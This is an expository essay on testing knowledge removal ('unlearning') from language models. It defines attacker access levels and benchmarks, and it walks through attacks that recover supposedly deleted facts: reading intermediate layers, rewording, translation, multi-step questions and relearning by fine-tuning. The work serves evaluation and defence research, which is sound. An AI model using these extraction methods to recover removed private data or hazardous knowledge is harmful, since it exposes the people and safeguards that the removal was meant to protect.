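# What an attacker may see: access levels in tests of knowledge removal from language models

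## Removing knowledge from a model and testing whether it is gone

Knowledge removal, which most of the literature calls machine unlearning, means changing a trained language model to remove specified data or knowledge while keeping its other abilities. A person may ask a company to delete what its model has learned about them, or a laboratory may want to prevent its model from helping someone build a biological weapon. Retraining a large model from scratch without the unwanted material usually costs too much, so researchers alter the existing model. They then have to test whether the removal worked, which Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) describe in *OpenUnlearning* as arguably no easier than the removal itself.

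An early experiment showed that a deleted fact can often still be found inside the model. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) took facts that GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, could state correctly. They edited the model, one fact at a time, to reply "I don't know" instead. The edits moved the probability of the new reply about 99% of the way to certainty. They then looked at the model's intermediate layers, the stages of computation between question and reply, and collected the 20 words that ranked highest there. The deleted answer was among them about 55% of the time. In the paper's illustration, the answer "Spain" rises among the candidates partway through the computation and is gone by the last layer.

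When a question clearly calls for a country, an attacker allowed twenty guesses will sometimes be right by luck. But luck is unlikely to explain all the correct guesses, because in a related experiment, where the edit was meant to make the model reply with the meaningless word "dummy", a single guess was right up to 18% of the time.

GPT-J is an old model, but the same split turns up with current removal methods. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, asked a model about a deleted news story: in what year did Paul O'Grady host Elton John's stag party? The model answered 2004. A small decoder reading one of its late layers produced 2005, which is correct. (They had trained that decoder on 80% of the deleted questions and answers, so an outsider could not easily have built it.)

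### Why silence is weak evidence

When a model declines to answer, it may have lost the fact, or training may have taught it to give a different response instead. The reply looks the same either way. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) raise this problem in *TOFU*, and one of the removal methods they test is an example, since it trains the model on a hundred variants of "I do not know the answer". A wrong answer is hardly better evidence of removal than a refusal. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, warns that a method judged only by whether the right answer disappears can make the model confabulate, or can leave the knowledge intact behind a refusal.

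Changing the form of a question is sometimes enough to show whether a model has lost knowledge or is only withholding it. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, trained Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions such as "What is the capital of Canada?" It refused all 159. They then had a much weaker model propose candidate answers (Toronto, Vancouver, Ottawa) and measured how strongly the refusing model leaned towards "Yes" when asked about each. When the true answer was among the candidates, the refusing model picked it about 91% of the time, compared with 96% for the original model.

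So the knowledge was still there, but an attacker may not have gained anything from the procedure, because over all 159 facts it did no better than the weak model's own majority answers.

### The parts of a model

Canada's capital will do as a running example. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text "The capital of Canada is", it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a possible continuation. These scores are the logits, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities:

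$$p_i = \frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_j e^{v_j}}$$

Here $v_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The software running the model uses these probabilities to pick a token, ideally "Ottawa", then adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The activations, or hidden states, are the numbers that each layer passes to the next while the model processes a text. The weights are the billions of stored numbers that determine how any text becomes activations and then logits. When the model isn't running, its knowledge about Ottawa is stored only in the weights. Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts the weights. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment, such as just before or after somebody removes the fact about Ottawa.

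The formula that turns logits into probabilities allows an answer to disappear from a model's output while remaining in its activations. Adding 2 to every logit, so that 5, 3 and 1 become 7, 5 and 3, leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the model's final step turns a difference in the activations into an equal shift of all the logits, nobody reading the output can see that difference, however much it encodes. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Leakage through the output depends on the final step, while the information in the activations depends on the layers before it, and the output can leak nothing even when the activations hold an arbitrarily large amount. The proof shows that this can happen, but experiments are needed to find out how often removal methods cause it.

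### Exact and approximate unlearning

The forget set is the data or facts to be removed, and the retain set is what the model should keep. Exact unlearning means retraining without the forget set, or following an equivalent procedure, so that the new model never learned from it. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call retraining the best approach by definition but say it is often intractable.

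Exact unlearning guarantees that the forget set no longer influences the model, but the model may still be able to answer questions about what the set contained. If the forget set is one encyclopaedia article on Ottawa, a model retrained without it will still name the capital of Canada, because thousands of other texts contain that fact.

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights to imitate the effect of retraining, at far lower cost. Most methods fit a template that Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write as

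$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $D_f$ and $D_r$ for the forget and retain sets, and $\lambda$ for how much the developer cares about collateral damage. The methods differ mainly in the forget term $\ell_f$, and three of them recur throughout the literature.

Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, changing the weights so that the model predicts the forget set worse. The updates do not weaken once the model has stopped predicting the text, so the weights keep changing and the model ends up producing gibberish.

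Negative preference optimization (NPO) pushes in the same direction but eases off on each example as the model forgets it. Its loss is

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right), \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $r$ compares the probability that the model now gives to the unwanted answer $y$ with the probability it gave originally, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the push fades. Differentiating gives gradient ascent multiplied by a weight of $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. That weight is 1 at the start, when $r=1$. With $\beta = 1$ it has dropped to about 0.02 by the time the answer is a hundred times less likely than before.

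Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes a chosen layer's activations towards a random vector on forget-set text and keeps them near their original values on other text.

The evidence is mixed on whether these methods erase knowledge or only hide it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a readout that detects knowledge a model is concealing, for example because a prompt told it to deceive. After RMU and NPO, the readout falls to the level it shows for things the model never knew, which is evidence against the idea that these methods only train a model to withhold answers. But the paper counts knowledge as erased when no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, and it acknowledges that light fine-tuning can restore some of it. Reisizadeh and colleagues extracted facts from NPO and RMU models using a decoder trained on deleted answers. The two findings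 are compatible because they come from different instruments, and detecting nothing with one does not guarantee that the other will detect nothing.

### Three benchmarks and what their scores mean

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. The team filtered out the truly dangerous material, so the questions cover its precursors and topics close to it. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) reports roughly 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. The tester takes the letter from A to D with the highest logit as the model's answer, so a model cannot lower its score just by writing a refusal.

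Li and colleagues lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3%. They used CUT, a close relative of RMU that steers activations towards those of a novice in the subject. A model that can answer a share $k$ of the questions and guesses evenly among four options on the rest scores $k + (1-k)/4$. Corrected for guessing, the share Zephyr-7B could answer therefore fell from about 54% to about 6%. A score far below 25% would suggest that knowledge remains, since a model can avoid the right option that reliably only if it can identify it.

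A score near 25% shows that the model fails on multiple-choice questions. Fan and colleagues argue that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates how well removal worked, because it doesn't measure what a model writes in free-form answers. For example, RMU has a better WMDP score (31.2%) than NPO (42.5%) in the comparison that Reisizadeh and colleagues cite, but it leaked substantially more when their decoder wrote free-form answers from the activations.

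TOFU, the work of Maini and colleagues, is a test of removing people. GPT-4 invented 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. The experimenter fine-tunes a model on all of them and then tries to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors do not exist, the experimenter knows exactly where the model learned about them and can cheaply train a comparison model that never did. For each question the test computes a truth ratio,

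$$R = \frac{\text{average probability of several false answers}}{\text{probability of the true answer, reworded}}$$

with probabilities adjusted for length. One invented author, Carmen Montenegro, writes historical fiction; a model that still knows this gives "historical fiction" a much higher probability than "romance", and $R$ is small.

The main score, forget quality, is the p-value from a statistical test of whether the truth ratios of the altered model and the comparison model follow the same distribution. A high value means that the test did not detect a difference, and a value below 0.05 is conventionally taken as evidence of one. The test is less likely to detect a difference with less data, so the smallest task, with two authors and 40 questions, should be the easiest to pass. None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried, including gradient ascent, reached 0.05 on it.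 Zhang and colleagues later got reasonable results with NPO even when removing half of the authors.

*MUSE* (2024) covers text that someone might own, namely Harry Potter books and BBC news. *Unilogit* (2025) explains that the news articles date from after August 2023, so the base model, Llama 2, had no exposure to them until the experimenters trained it on them. Three of the *MUSE* scores measure removal. *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024) describes the test for verbatim memorization, in which the tester supplies the opening of a deleted passage and measures how closely the model's continuation matches the real one. The knowledge memorization score is based on questions about the content, and lower is better for both scores. The privacy-leakage score measures whether someone can detect that the text was in the training data, compared with a model retrained without it. Its ideal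 value is near zero, and *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) points out that a method can score too high or too low, because an unusually low probability for a text also reveals that it was removed.

A method can lower one of these scores much more than another. In Reisizadeh and colleagues' news tests, NPO cut verbatim memorization from 56.3 to 0.3 but knowledge memorization only from 63.7 to 41.3. The model had practically stopped reciting the articles but could still answer many questions about them. It is hard to say how many, because the knowledge score is based on overlapping words and has no fixed floor like WMDP's 25%.

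Dorna and colleagues tested how reliable such word-overlap scores are. They trained 30 models on the facts in a TOFU forget set and 30 on similar material without those facts. In pairs with one model from each group, the model trained on the facts scored higher about 79% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### A person's data and a dangerous ability

In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning, because the data to be removed is specific and identifiable. Maini and colleagues give the example of a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article. Few other texts would teach a model the same facts, and a model retrained without that article is a clear target for unlearning to match.

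The attacker in such a case wants something short, such as a phone number or a home address, and does not need to be sure which answer is right. Patil and colleagues observe that someone with a list of 20 candidates can try each one, as with passwords, or harass everyone on the list. The "attacker" may also be the person the information is about, who already knows the answer and wants to check that nobody else can get it.

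The knowledge behind a dangerous ability has no clear boundary. Li and colleagues assume that the developer has only samples of the hazardous field, so the removal must generalize to the rest. In their own experiments, the model also lost introductory virology. Barez and colleagues argue that deleting one route to a chemical may not remove the ability permanently, because a model can rebuild it from harmless knowledge it kept. This weakens exact unlearning as an ideal, since it is unclear which documents the developer should leave out of training.

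A person seeking such an ability needs help that works, often over many steps, and a novice with 20 candidate protocols probably could not tell which one was right. That person does not care which document the model learned from, or whether it relearned the material yesterday. If the developer has published the weights, the attacker can also fine-tune the model for as long as they like. Proud and Fram assume this kind of attacker. They accept that a developer can make recovery harder, but that no change to the weights can make it impossible for someone with enough computing power to train a model from scratch.

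A user who typed the original question into the edited GPT-J would have received an "I don't know" reply, but someone with the weights and 20 guesses would have recovered the answer from the same model more than half the time. A developer who reports that the knowledge has been removed still has to specify who can no longer get it, and with what access.

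## Defining the attacker: access, prior knowledge and budget

A claim of removal becomes exact once it includes the attacker. A developer has removed knowledge relative to a class of attackers if no attacker in the class, working within its budget, succeeds more often than a set rate:

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_b} S(a, M) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\mathcal{A}_b$ is the set of all attackers with the stated access and prior knowledge and a budget of at most $b$. $S(a, M)$ is the share of the deleted facts that attacker $a$ extracts from model $M$, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest share that the developer, or whoever is judging it, will tolerate.

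Nobody can check this directly, because the class includes attacks not yet invented. Testers instead run a few attacks and report the best score. The true maximum is at least that high, so a score clearly above $\varepsilon$ refutes the claim, but a score below $\varepsilon$ does not prove it.

The number of facts tested also matters. An attack that works 3% of the time would still recover none of 100 deleted facts in about one test in twenty ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.048$). So even if an attack recovers none of them, 100 facts are too few to support a claim that it succeeds less than, say, 1% of the time.

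### Counting success over B guesses

Patil and colleagues gave an early version of this standard. The attacker draws a set of $B$ candidate answers from the model for each deleted fact, and the attack counts as a success if the true answer is anywhere in the set. Over $N$ facts,

$$\text{AttackSuccess@}B = \frac{\text{number of facts } i \text{ with } y_i \in C_i}{N}$$

where $y_i$ is the true answer to question $i$ and $C_i$ is the attacker's set of $B$ candidates for it.

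With 100 deleted facts and $B = 20$, the attacker produces 100 lists of 20 candidates, or 2,000 candidates. If 38 of the lists contain the right answer, the score is 38/100, or 0.38. Wrong candidates don't lower the score, and the attacker doesn't have to know which entry on a list is right.

Earlier work usually counted an extraction only if the attacker got the answer in one attempt, which Patil and colleagues call overly strict. They justify a larger $B$ with the three cases from the previous section. When an attacker tries passwords, $B$ is the number of tries before the account locks. When an attacker harasses everyone on a list, which they call parallel pursuit, only the attacker's willingness to write to wrong addresses limits $B$. When data owners check on their own data, they or a regulator can choose $B$ and demand that no list of that length contain the answer.

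Their main experiment used GPT-J and 587 facts with one-token answers. They kept only facts that the model could state before the edit, since failing to extract a fact that the model never knew would make the removal look better than it was. This filter matters a lot, because GPT-J knew only 34% of the eligible facts in the collection they drew on. They then edited the model with ROME, a method that changes a weight matrix in a single layer, so that it replied "dummy". (The 55% success rate described earlier came from edits towards "I don't know", which protected the facts less well.)

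Two of their attacks read the model's intermediate layers. Head Projection collects the highest-ranked tokens at each layer, so five tokens from each of four layers would use up a budget of 20. Probability Delta collects the tokens whose probability rises or falls most between consecutive layers, which should catch an answer that rises and then vanishes, as "Spain" did. In their simpler, text-only attack, another model rewords the question and the attacker samples several replies to each rewording.

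With 20 guesses, the better layer-reading attack recovered 38% of the facts, and the rewording attack recovered 29%. Allowing more guesses hardly helped.

So on 100 facts, an attacker with the weights would get about 38 and an attacker with only text about 29. That gap is smaller than one might expect. But the attacker with the weights can also run the rewording attack, and the pooled lists would contain the answers to somewhere between 38 and 67 facts, depending on how much the two attacks overlap. (The pooled lists would hold up to 40 candidates each, so this would be a score at $B = 40$.)

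The result also depends heavily on the editing method and the data. MEMIT spreads an edit over several layers. On a different set of questions, Head Projection recovered 89% of the facts that MEMIT had supposedly deleted.

### Why B needs a chance baseline

An attacker with four guesses at a four-option question always gets it right, whatever the model knows. More generally, $B$ different guesses among $m$ equally likely answers succeed with probability $B/m$. Twenty guesses at a seven-digit phone number have about a 1 in 500,000 chance of including the right one. Twenty guesses at a country, out of roughly 200, have a 10% chance, and a higher one if the attacker starts with the countries that people tend to ask about.

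AttackSuccess@$B$ does not correct for this, but the correction for guessing on WMDP works here too. If guessing alone would get a share $c$ of the answers and the attack gets a share $s$, the share that really came from the model is about

$$\frac{s - c}{1 - c}$$

A score of 38% would fall to about 31% if all 100 deleted facts had been countries, but would not change noticeably if they had been phone numbers.

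Counting the possible answers is a crude way to find $c$, because real answers are rarely equally likely. Running the same attack on a model that never learned the facts would be better, and this is easy with a benchmark like TOFU, whose questions are about invented authors.

Chance can also enter through the scoring rule. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) gave a model the multiple-choice biology questions from WMDP and read its answers from the text it wrote. They scored any reply that was not one of the letters A to D as 25%, the value of a guess. After RMU, only 40% of the replies were readable, and about 40% of those were correct. The average is $0.4 \times 40 + 0.6 \times 25 = 31\%$, close to the roughly 30% they report. Anyone who saw only this average would conclude that the model was nearly guessing,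 but its readable answers were correct noticeably more often than guesses would be.

### Two axes of access

Attackers differ in how much of the model they can see or change, and in whether they have one version of it or two. These two axes make a grid with eight cells.

| What the attacker gets | After the removal only | Before and after the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A chatbot's user | A user who saved the old model's replies |
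| Text and output probabilities | A customer whose service returns probabilities | The same customer, with the old probabilities on file |
| All of that, and activations | An auditor who may read the layers but not train the model | An auditor with both checkpoints |
| All of that, and weights the attacker can change | Someone who downloads the new weights | Someone who downloaded both sets of weights |

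An attacker with the weights can run the model, read its layers, compute its probabilities and sample text from it, and can therefore imitate any attacker higher in the same column. Likewise, an attacker with both versions can ignore the old one and imitate an attacker who has only the new one. So if a model truly passes in one cell, meaning no attacker there succeeds, it also passes in every cell above it, to its left, or both.

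The imitation works only if the two attackers have the same prior knowledge and the one with the weights has the budget to run the model. It also applies only to the model itself. A chatbot with a search tool may find "Ottawa" on the web, which an attacker can't reproduce from the weights alone.

This gives only a partial order, because six of the 28 pairs formed by the eight cells cannot be ranked. In each of those six, one attacker sees more of a single version, while the other sees two versions but less of each.

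An attacker's access affects which removals they can defeat. Suppose one attacker has output probabilities from the model before and after removal, and another has only the new model's weights. Only the first can measure how the predictions changed, and only the second can train the new model further. If the model was retrained without a text, its weights hold no trace of that text for the second attacker to find, but *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang et al., 2025) shows that the first can extract it using the difference between the two versions. If both versions refuse to answer and the knowledge survives in the weights, the second attacker can succeed where the first fails, because further training may undo the refusal.

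An attacker who has the old version of the model can often just ask it for the deleted fact. Comparing the two versions helps when the old one would give only part of the answer, or when the attacker wants something else, such as whether a particular text was among those deleted. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies such an attacker, a customer who already has the text and submits it to the service before and after the removal.

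Researchers disagree about how realistic it is to assume that an attacker has both versions of the model. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), who work on image classifiers, argue in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* that operators normally overwrite the old model at once, so an attacker rarely sees both. Wu and colleagues reply, in effect, that people who use open-weight models often save earlier snapshots, and that a customer may have kept the probabilities from an earlier extraction attempt. Both sides are probably right about the systems they have in mind. Overwriting the file on a company's server works well if that is the only copy, but it doesn't affect copies that other people have downloaded.

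An attacker with the new weights may also be able to build a substitute for the old version. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) assumes access to the original model or to an equivalent, which the attacker obtains by fine-tuning the protections away. Where this works, the bottom two cells of the grid are almost the same. Fine-tuning would not work against exact retraining, because it cannot restore a text that the new model was never trained on unless the attacker supplies that text.

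### A failed attack is weaker evidence than a pass

The grid's order applies to true passes, but a test can only show that particular attacks failed. Patil and colleagues' own defences show how misleading a failed attack can be.

The strongest defence, Max-Entropy, edits the model so that its intermediate layers, as well as its last one, spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary when someone asks about the deleted fact. Against this defence, Head Projection and Probability Delta, the two attacks that need the weights, recovered 1.7% and 2.4% of the facts, down from 37% and 38%. The rewording attack still recovered 28%, and because it needs only text, the facts are not safe from attackers with or without the weights.

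An attacker with the weights can also reword questions, so that attacker's success rate is at least 28%, more than ten times the figure from the layer-reading attacks.

They also tried to defend against rewording by deleting each fact for several wordings of the question at once. This worked only when the attacker used exactly the same rewordings. Otherwise, the text-only attack still recovered 29%, and the layer-reading attacks recovered 56% and 61%, more than they had against the simple "dummy" edit. A more aggressive edit made rewording less successful, but it also lowered accuracy by about 28 points on related facts that the model was supposed to keep.

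Defences seem to vary in how well they hold up against attacks they were not built for. The Head Projection defence, which keeps the answer out of the top-ranked tokens at each layer, cut the success rate of the Head Projection attack to 4%, but the Probability Delta attack still succeeded 20% of the time. The Max-Entropy defence held up against both. In the introduction to the first version of their paper, Patil and colleagues wrote that the defences fare worse on attacks they were not designed for. In the published introduction, they wrote that the defences fare well on a second attack that also reads the model's layers. The numbers are the same in both versions, and the first description fits Head Projection while the second fits Max-Entropy.

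If a weak attacker succeeds, every stronger attacker could do the same. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) uses a deliberately weak attacker who asks plain questions in various formats and never optimizes a prompt. It finds that removal methods struggle to guarantee security even then. If a method fails this test, we can reject a claim that it resists attackers with access to the weights, without inspecting the activations.

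A successful attack by a strong attacker refutes fewer claims than one by a weak attacker. The designers of RMU assumed an attacker without access to the weights, as *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* acknowledges before attacking RMU with that access. Breaking RMU this way shows that knowledge is still in the weights, but not that RMU fails against the attacker its designers assumed.

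### Prior knowledge and budget

A description of an attacker needs to list prior knowledge separately from access. Two people using the same chatbot have the same access, but one who knows the opening paragraph of a deleted article is much more dangerous than one who knows only that it had something to do with Canada. Papers vary widely in how much prior knowledge they assume.

Wu and colleagues give their attacker the first half of each deleted passage by default. They justify this with the example of medical records, where somebody might know a patient's name and date of birth and want the rest. Patil and colleagues do not assume that the attacker has the exact text that preceded the sensitive information in training. Jang and colleagues let the attacker know which dataset the developer removed. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025), the attacker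 knows both the training algorithm and the removal algorithm, and so can train private copies, called shadow models, to learn how removal changes what an outsider can observe.

If an attacker already knows enough, the attack no longer tests the model. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025), which covers fine-tuned models in general rather than knowledge removal, points out that inferring a property of a secret dataset becomes trivial for someone with a sample from the same source. The same problem arises when a tester gives the attacker part of the forget set. Only recovery of the rest should count, since the attacker may otherwise get credit for repeating what the tester supplied.

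The budget can limit guesses, queries, data or computation. AttackSuccess@$B$ limits only guesses. In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) instead limit data and computation. Their relearning attacker has the new weights and part of the forget set, and may use at most 400 samples, 150 training steps and one GPU. They argue, surely correctly, that a method which fails within these limits is unlikely to withstand a better-equipped attacker. But a method that withstands 150 steps may still fail at 1,500, so a claim based on such a test has to include the number of steps.

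### What "black-box" means

Most papers reduce the attacker's access, prior knowledge and budget to a single label, either "black-box", "gray-box" or "white-box". These labels mean different things in different papers, though readers tend to assume their meaning is fixed.

| Work | Label | What the attacker has | Versions of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patil and colleagues | Black-box | Sampled text | After |
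| Yan and colleagues | Black-box | Text, without the logits; knows the model family | After |
| Jang and colleagues | Black-box | Text and logits; knows which dataset the developer removed | After |
| Zheng and colleagues | Black-box | A probability for every class | After |
| *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* | Black-box | Answers to queries; knows the training and removal algorithms | After |
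| Du and colleagues | "Strict" black-box | A score, such as the loss, for a text the attacker submits | Before and after |
| *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* | Grey-box | Sampled text; knows the fine-tuning procedure and the size of the dataset, and has similar data | One (no removal) |
| Patil and colleagues | White-box | Weights, used to read activations | After |
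| Yan and colleagues | White-box | Weights to train further; has part of the forget set | After |
| *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* | White-box | Weights and activations, both changeable | Before and after, or a substitute for the old version |
| Du and colleagues | White-box | Weights | Before and after |

The six black-box attackers in the table fall into at least three cells of the grid. In Du and colleagues' "strict" case, the attacker gets a numerical score from two versions of the model, although they describe this case as the least that an attacker could have in practice. Patil and colleagues' black-box attacker gets text from one version. A method that resists the black-box attacks in one of these papers may therefore not resist those in another.

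The grey-box attacker in the table sees the same things as Patil and colleagues' black-box attacker and differs only in prior knowledge, though this isn't clear from the label.

*Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) defines white-box, grey-box and black-box attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows the architecture, parameters, algorithms and data, while a grey-box attacker knows only some of these. Someone who downloads a model's weights without its training data would therefore be a grey-box attacker under this definition but a white-box attacker under Patil and colleagues' definition. The black-box category includes attacks that compare the model before and after unlearning. One of these attacks needs the model's confidence in every possible label, while another needs only the top label.

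Their survey does separate some things that the labels combine. It records whether the attacker contributed data, can request deletions or only uses the model, and at which stage the attack takes place. It has no separate entry for which versions of the model the attacker can query, although it discusses at length what attackers can learn by comparing versions.

### Testing a threat table

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) assigns an access level to each kind of threat. In its scheme, a black-box attacker sends prompts and sees outputs. A gray-box attacker also knows structural facts, such as the model's architecture or that the developer applied a particular removal method. A white-box attacker has the weights, gradients and activations. The table below compares the paper's assignments with the access that the attacks it describes require.

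| Threat | Access level in the survey | What the attacks need |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized personal data | Gray-box (membership inference, relearning) | Text for targeted prompting; usually probabilities for membership inference; changeable weights for relearning |
| Hazardous knowledge | Black-box to white-box | Anything from text to changeable weights |
| Copyrighted text | Black-box (verbatim extraction) | Text, and often the opening of the work |
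| Hallucinated associations | Black-box (ordinary use) | No attacker |
| Backdoors | White-box | Text, and knowledge of the trigger |

The personal-data row does not fit the survey's definitions. Relearning means training the model further, which requires its weights or a hosted fine-tuning service. The gray-box definition includes neither, and knowing the model's architecture is not enough. Shankar and colleagues call gray-box conditions the most relevant for open-source models, but anyone can download such a model's weights and become a white-box attacker.

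The mistake affects their advice for personal data, where they recommend an intermediate defence that weakens the knowledge inside the model without fully removing it. They also hold that only what they call true forgetting, where the model behaves like one retrained without the data, offers any protection against a white-box attacker. If relearning belongs in the row, then by their own reasoning they should recommend true forgetting there.

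The backdoor row has the opposite error. In a backdoor attack, someone plants a trigger phrase in the training data, and the model misbehaves whenever the phrase appears in a prompt. Shankar and colleagues note that this works against a deployed black-box system because the attacker knows the trigger, yet they list the access as white-box. The attacker has text-only access and prior knowledge of the trigger.

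If the table is about removal, hallucinations don't belong in it. The survey itself says there is no specific training example to remove, and the "adversary" is an ordinary user who believes a false answer.

The copyright row is the most defensible, because anyone who can get a chatbot to recite a chapter has shown, without access to the weights, that the text is still there. But the survey considers it enough here to stop the model from reciting the text under ordinary prompting. A publisher preparing a lawsuit has every reason to search systematically for a prompt that works, and the survey warns elsewhere that this protection fails against such a search.

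For hazardous knowledge, the remaining case, the survey lists the whole range of access from black-box to white-box. This is accurate, but a developer can't use it to choose a test. The entry is the same for a company that serves its model through a chatbot and a laboratory that publishes its weights, even though the laboratory has to plan for an attacker who can retrain the model on their own hardware.

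## Text-only access

An attacker with text-only access can only send prompts and read the replies. Most chatbot users have this level of access. The replies come from the whole service, so if the developer filters prompts or outputs, the attacker sees only what gets through.

Text-only access varies a great deal. One attacker may ask a question once, while another sends thousands of queries or repeats the same question a hundred times. Some services let customers write the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. If a model reasons in writing before it answers, it also matters whether the service shows that reasoning. Yoon, Jeung and No found in *R-TOFU* that removal methods aimed only at the final answers leave substantial traces of the deleted data in the reasoning.

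The attacker may also control how the service picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the same prompt gets the same reply every time. Otherwise the software draws a token at random, and two settings shape the draw. The temperature $T$ divides the logits, so that

$$p_i \propto e^{v_i/T}$$

A token half as likely as the leading one at $T = 1$ is only 1/32 as likely at $T = 0.2$. The top-p setting keeps only the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With top-p at 0.2, the leading token is the only candidate whenever its probability is at least 20%.

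### Why a fact can survive on some routes

Suppose a developer trains a model to stop answering "What is the capital of Canada?" The training changes the weights until the model's reply to that question changes, but it may not include "In which city does Canada's parliament sit?" Whether the model still answers the second question depends on how much of the computation the two questions share.

Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, recovered supposedly forgotten facts with multi-step questions and with other names for the same person or thing. Their project page, *Beyond the Unlearning Mirage*, explains this using the models' activations. Direct questions usually run through a dominant pathway, which the removal disrupts, while multi-step questions use other pathways that often remain intact.

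The simplest test is to reword the question. *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) explains that this works because edits generalize imperfectly to rephrasings. By rewording alone, Patil and colleagues recovered 29% of the facts they had deleted.

Translation goes further from the original wording, and the evidence conflicts on whether it recovers removed knowledge. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) explains that removal in one language may carry over to the others if a model stores a fact in much the same weights for every language. Removal mostly didn't carry over in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), where a model learned a set of facts in English, Chinese and Russian. Removing them in English lowered its English score by 93 points but its Chinese score by only 9 and its Russian score by 4. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*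 (2026), by contrast, describes a test with 40 deleted questions translated into seven languages. German leaked the most, at 10% of the answers, and Spanish leaked 5%, while adversarial prompts in English recovered far more.

One possible reason for the difference is that a model could never answer in the other language. Before any removal, the model that learned its facts in English, Chinese and Russian scored 97 in English but only 19 in German. A low score on translated questions therefore means little unless the tester also knows the model's score on them before the removal.

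Multi-step questions ask for something that follows from the deleted fact. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, give the example of Louis Joseph, a citizen of France. If the model won't name his country, an attacker can ask on which continent he held citizenship. They built six types of multi-step question and tested them on three models and six removal methods. On Llama-3.1-8B, NPO cut accuracy by 72% on direct questions, but by only 31% on questions answered by elimination and 27% on questions answered by reasoning backwards from a false consequence.

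Indirect questions sometimes recover less of the removed knowledge than direct ones. Gradient ascent on the same model cut accuracy by 83% on questions about simple chains of facts and by 72% on direct questions. Answering a chained question requires every fact in the chain, so a removal that damages neighbouring facts can reduce accuracy more on indirect questions than on direct ones.

*Step-by-Step Reasoning Attack* (Sinha, Baser and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for such questions. A helper model that still has the deleted knowledge reasons through a fact step by step, and each step becomes a new question for the altered model. With a removal method called Opt-Out on a Llama model, 62.5% of direct questions about Harry Potter succeeded, compared with 35% of those that only implied the fact and 20% of indirect ones. With another method, WHP, the order was reversed, and 40% of indirect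 questions succeeded, compared with 27.5% of direct ones. The paper's abstract attributes the 62.5% to WHP, but its results attribute it to Opt-Out.

The transcripts are more informative than the percentages. When asked to name the school where Harry Potter was sorted, the WHP model replied that it had no information on a school called "Hogwarts", although the question had not mentioned that name.

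Their scoring deserves some caution. They report that RMU failed on 100% of questions, but their example reply is a long list of frogs and birds. The model is badly damaged, but that reply doesn't reveal where Harry Potter went to school.

### An early black-box evaluation

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) ran one of the first broad tests that used only prompts. They removed biology or cybersecurity knowledge from two open models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, using RMU and an older method, LLMU. In their version, LLMU combines gradient ascent on the unwanted text with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on other text.

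They then changed the prompts. Some versions placed five answered questions from another subject before the real one, to encourage the model to answer. Others replaced technical terms with everyday words, turned the question into a poem, added filler text or translated it. For each model they reported the version that worked best. These are some of the results on WMDP, where guessing scores 25%:

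| Model, method and subject | Most effective prompt | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy when the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LLMU, biology | Hindi | 3.0% → 37.4% | 59.4% → 48.6% |
| Llama, LLMU, cybersecurity | Farsi | 1.0% → 17.8% | 51.4% → 46.8% |
| Zephyr, RMU, biology | Hindi | 14.6% → 29.3% | 39.1% → 32.1% |
| Zephyr, RMU, cybersecurity | Five law questions first | 10.6% → 24.1% | 39.8% → 37.3% |

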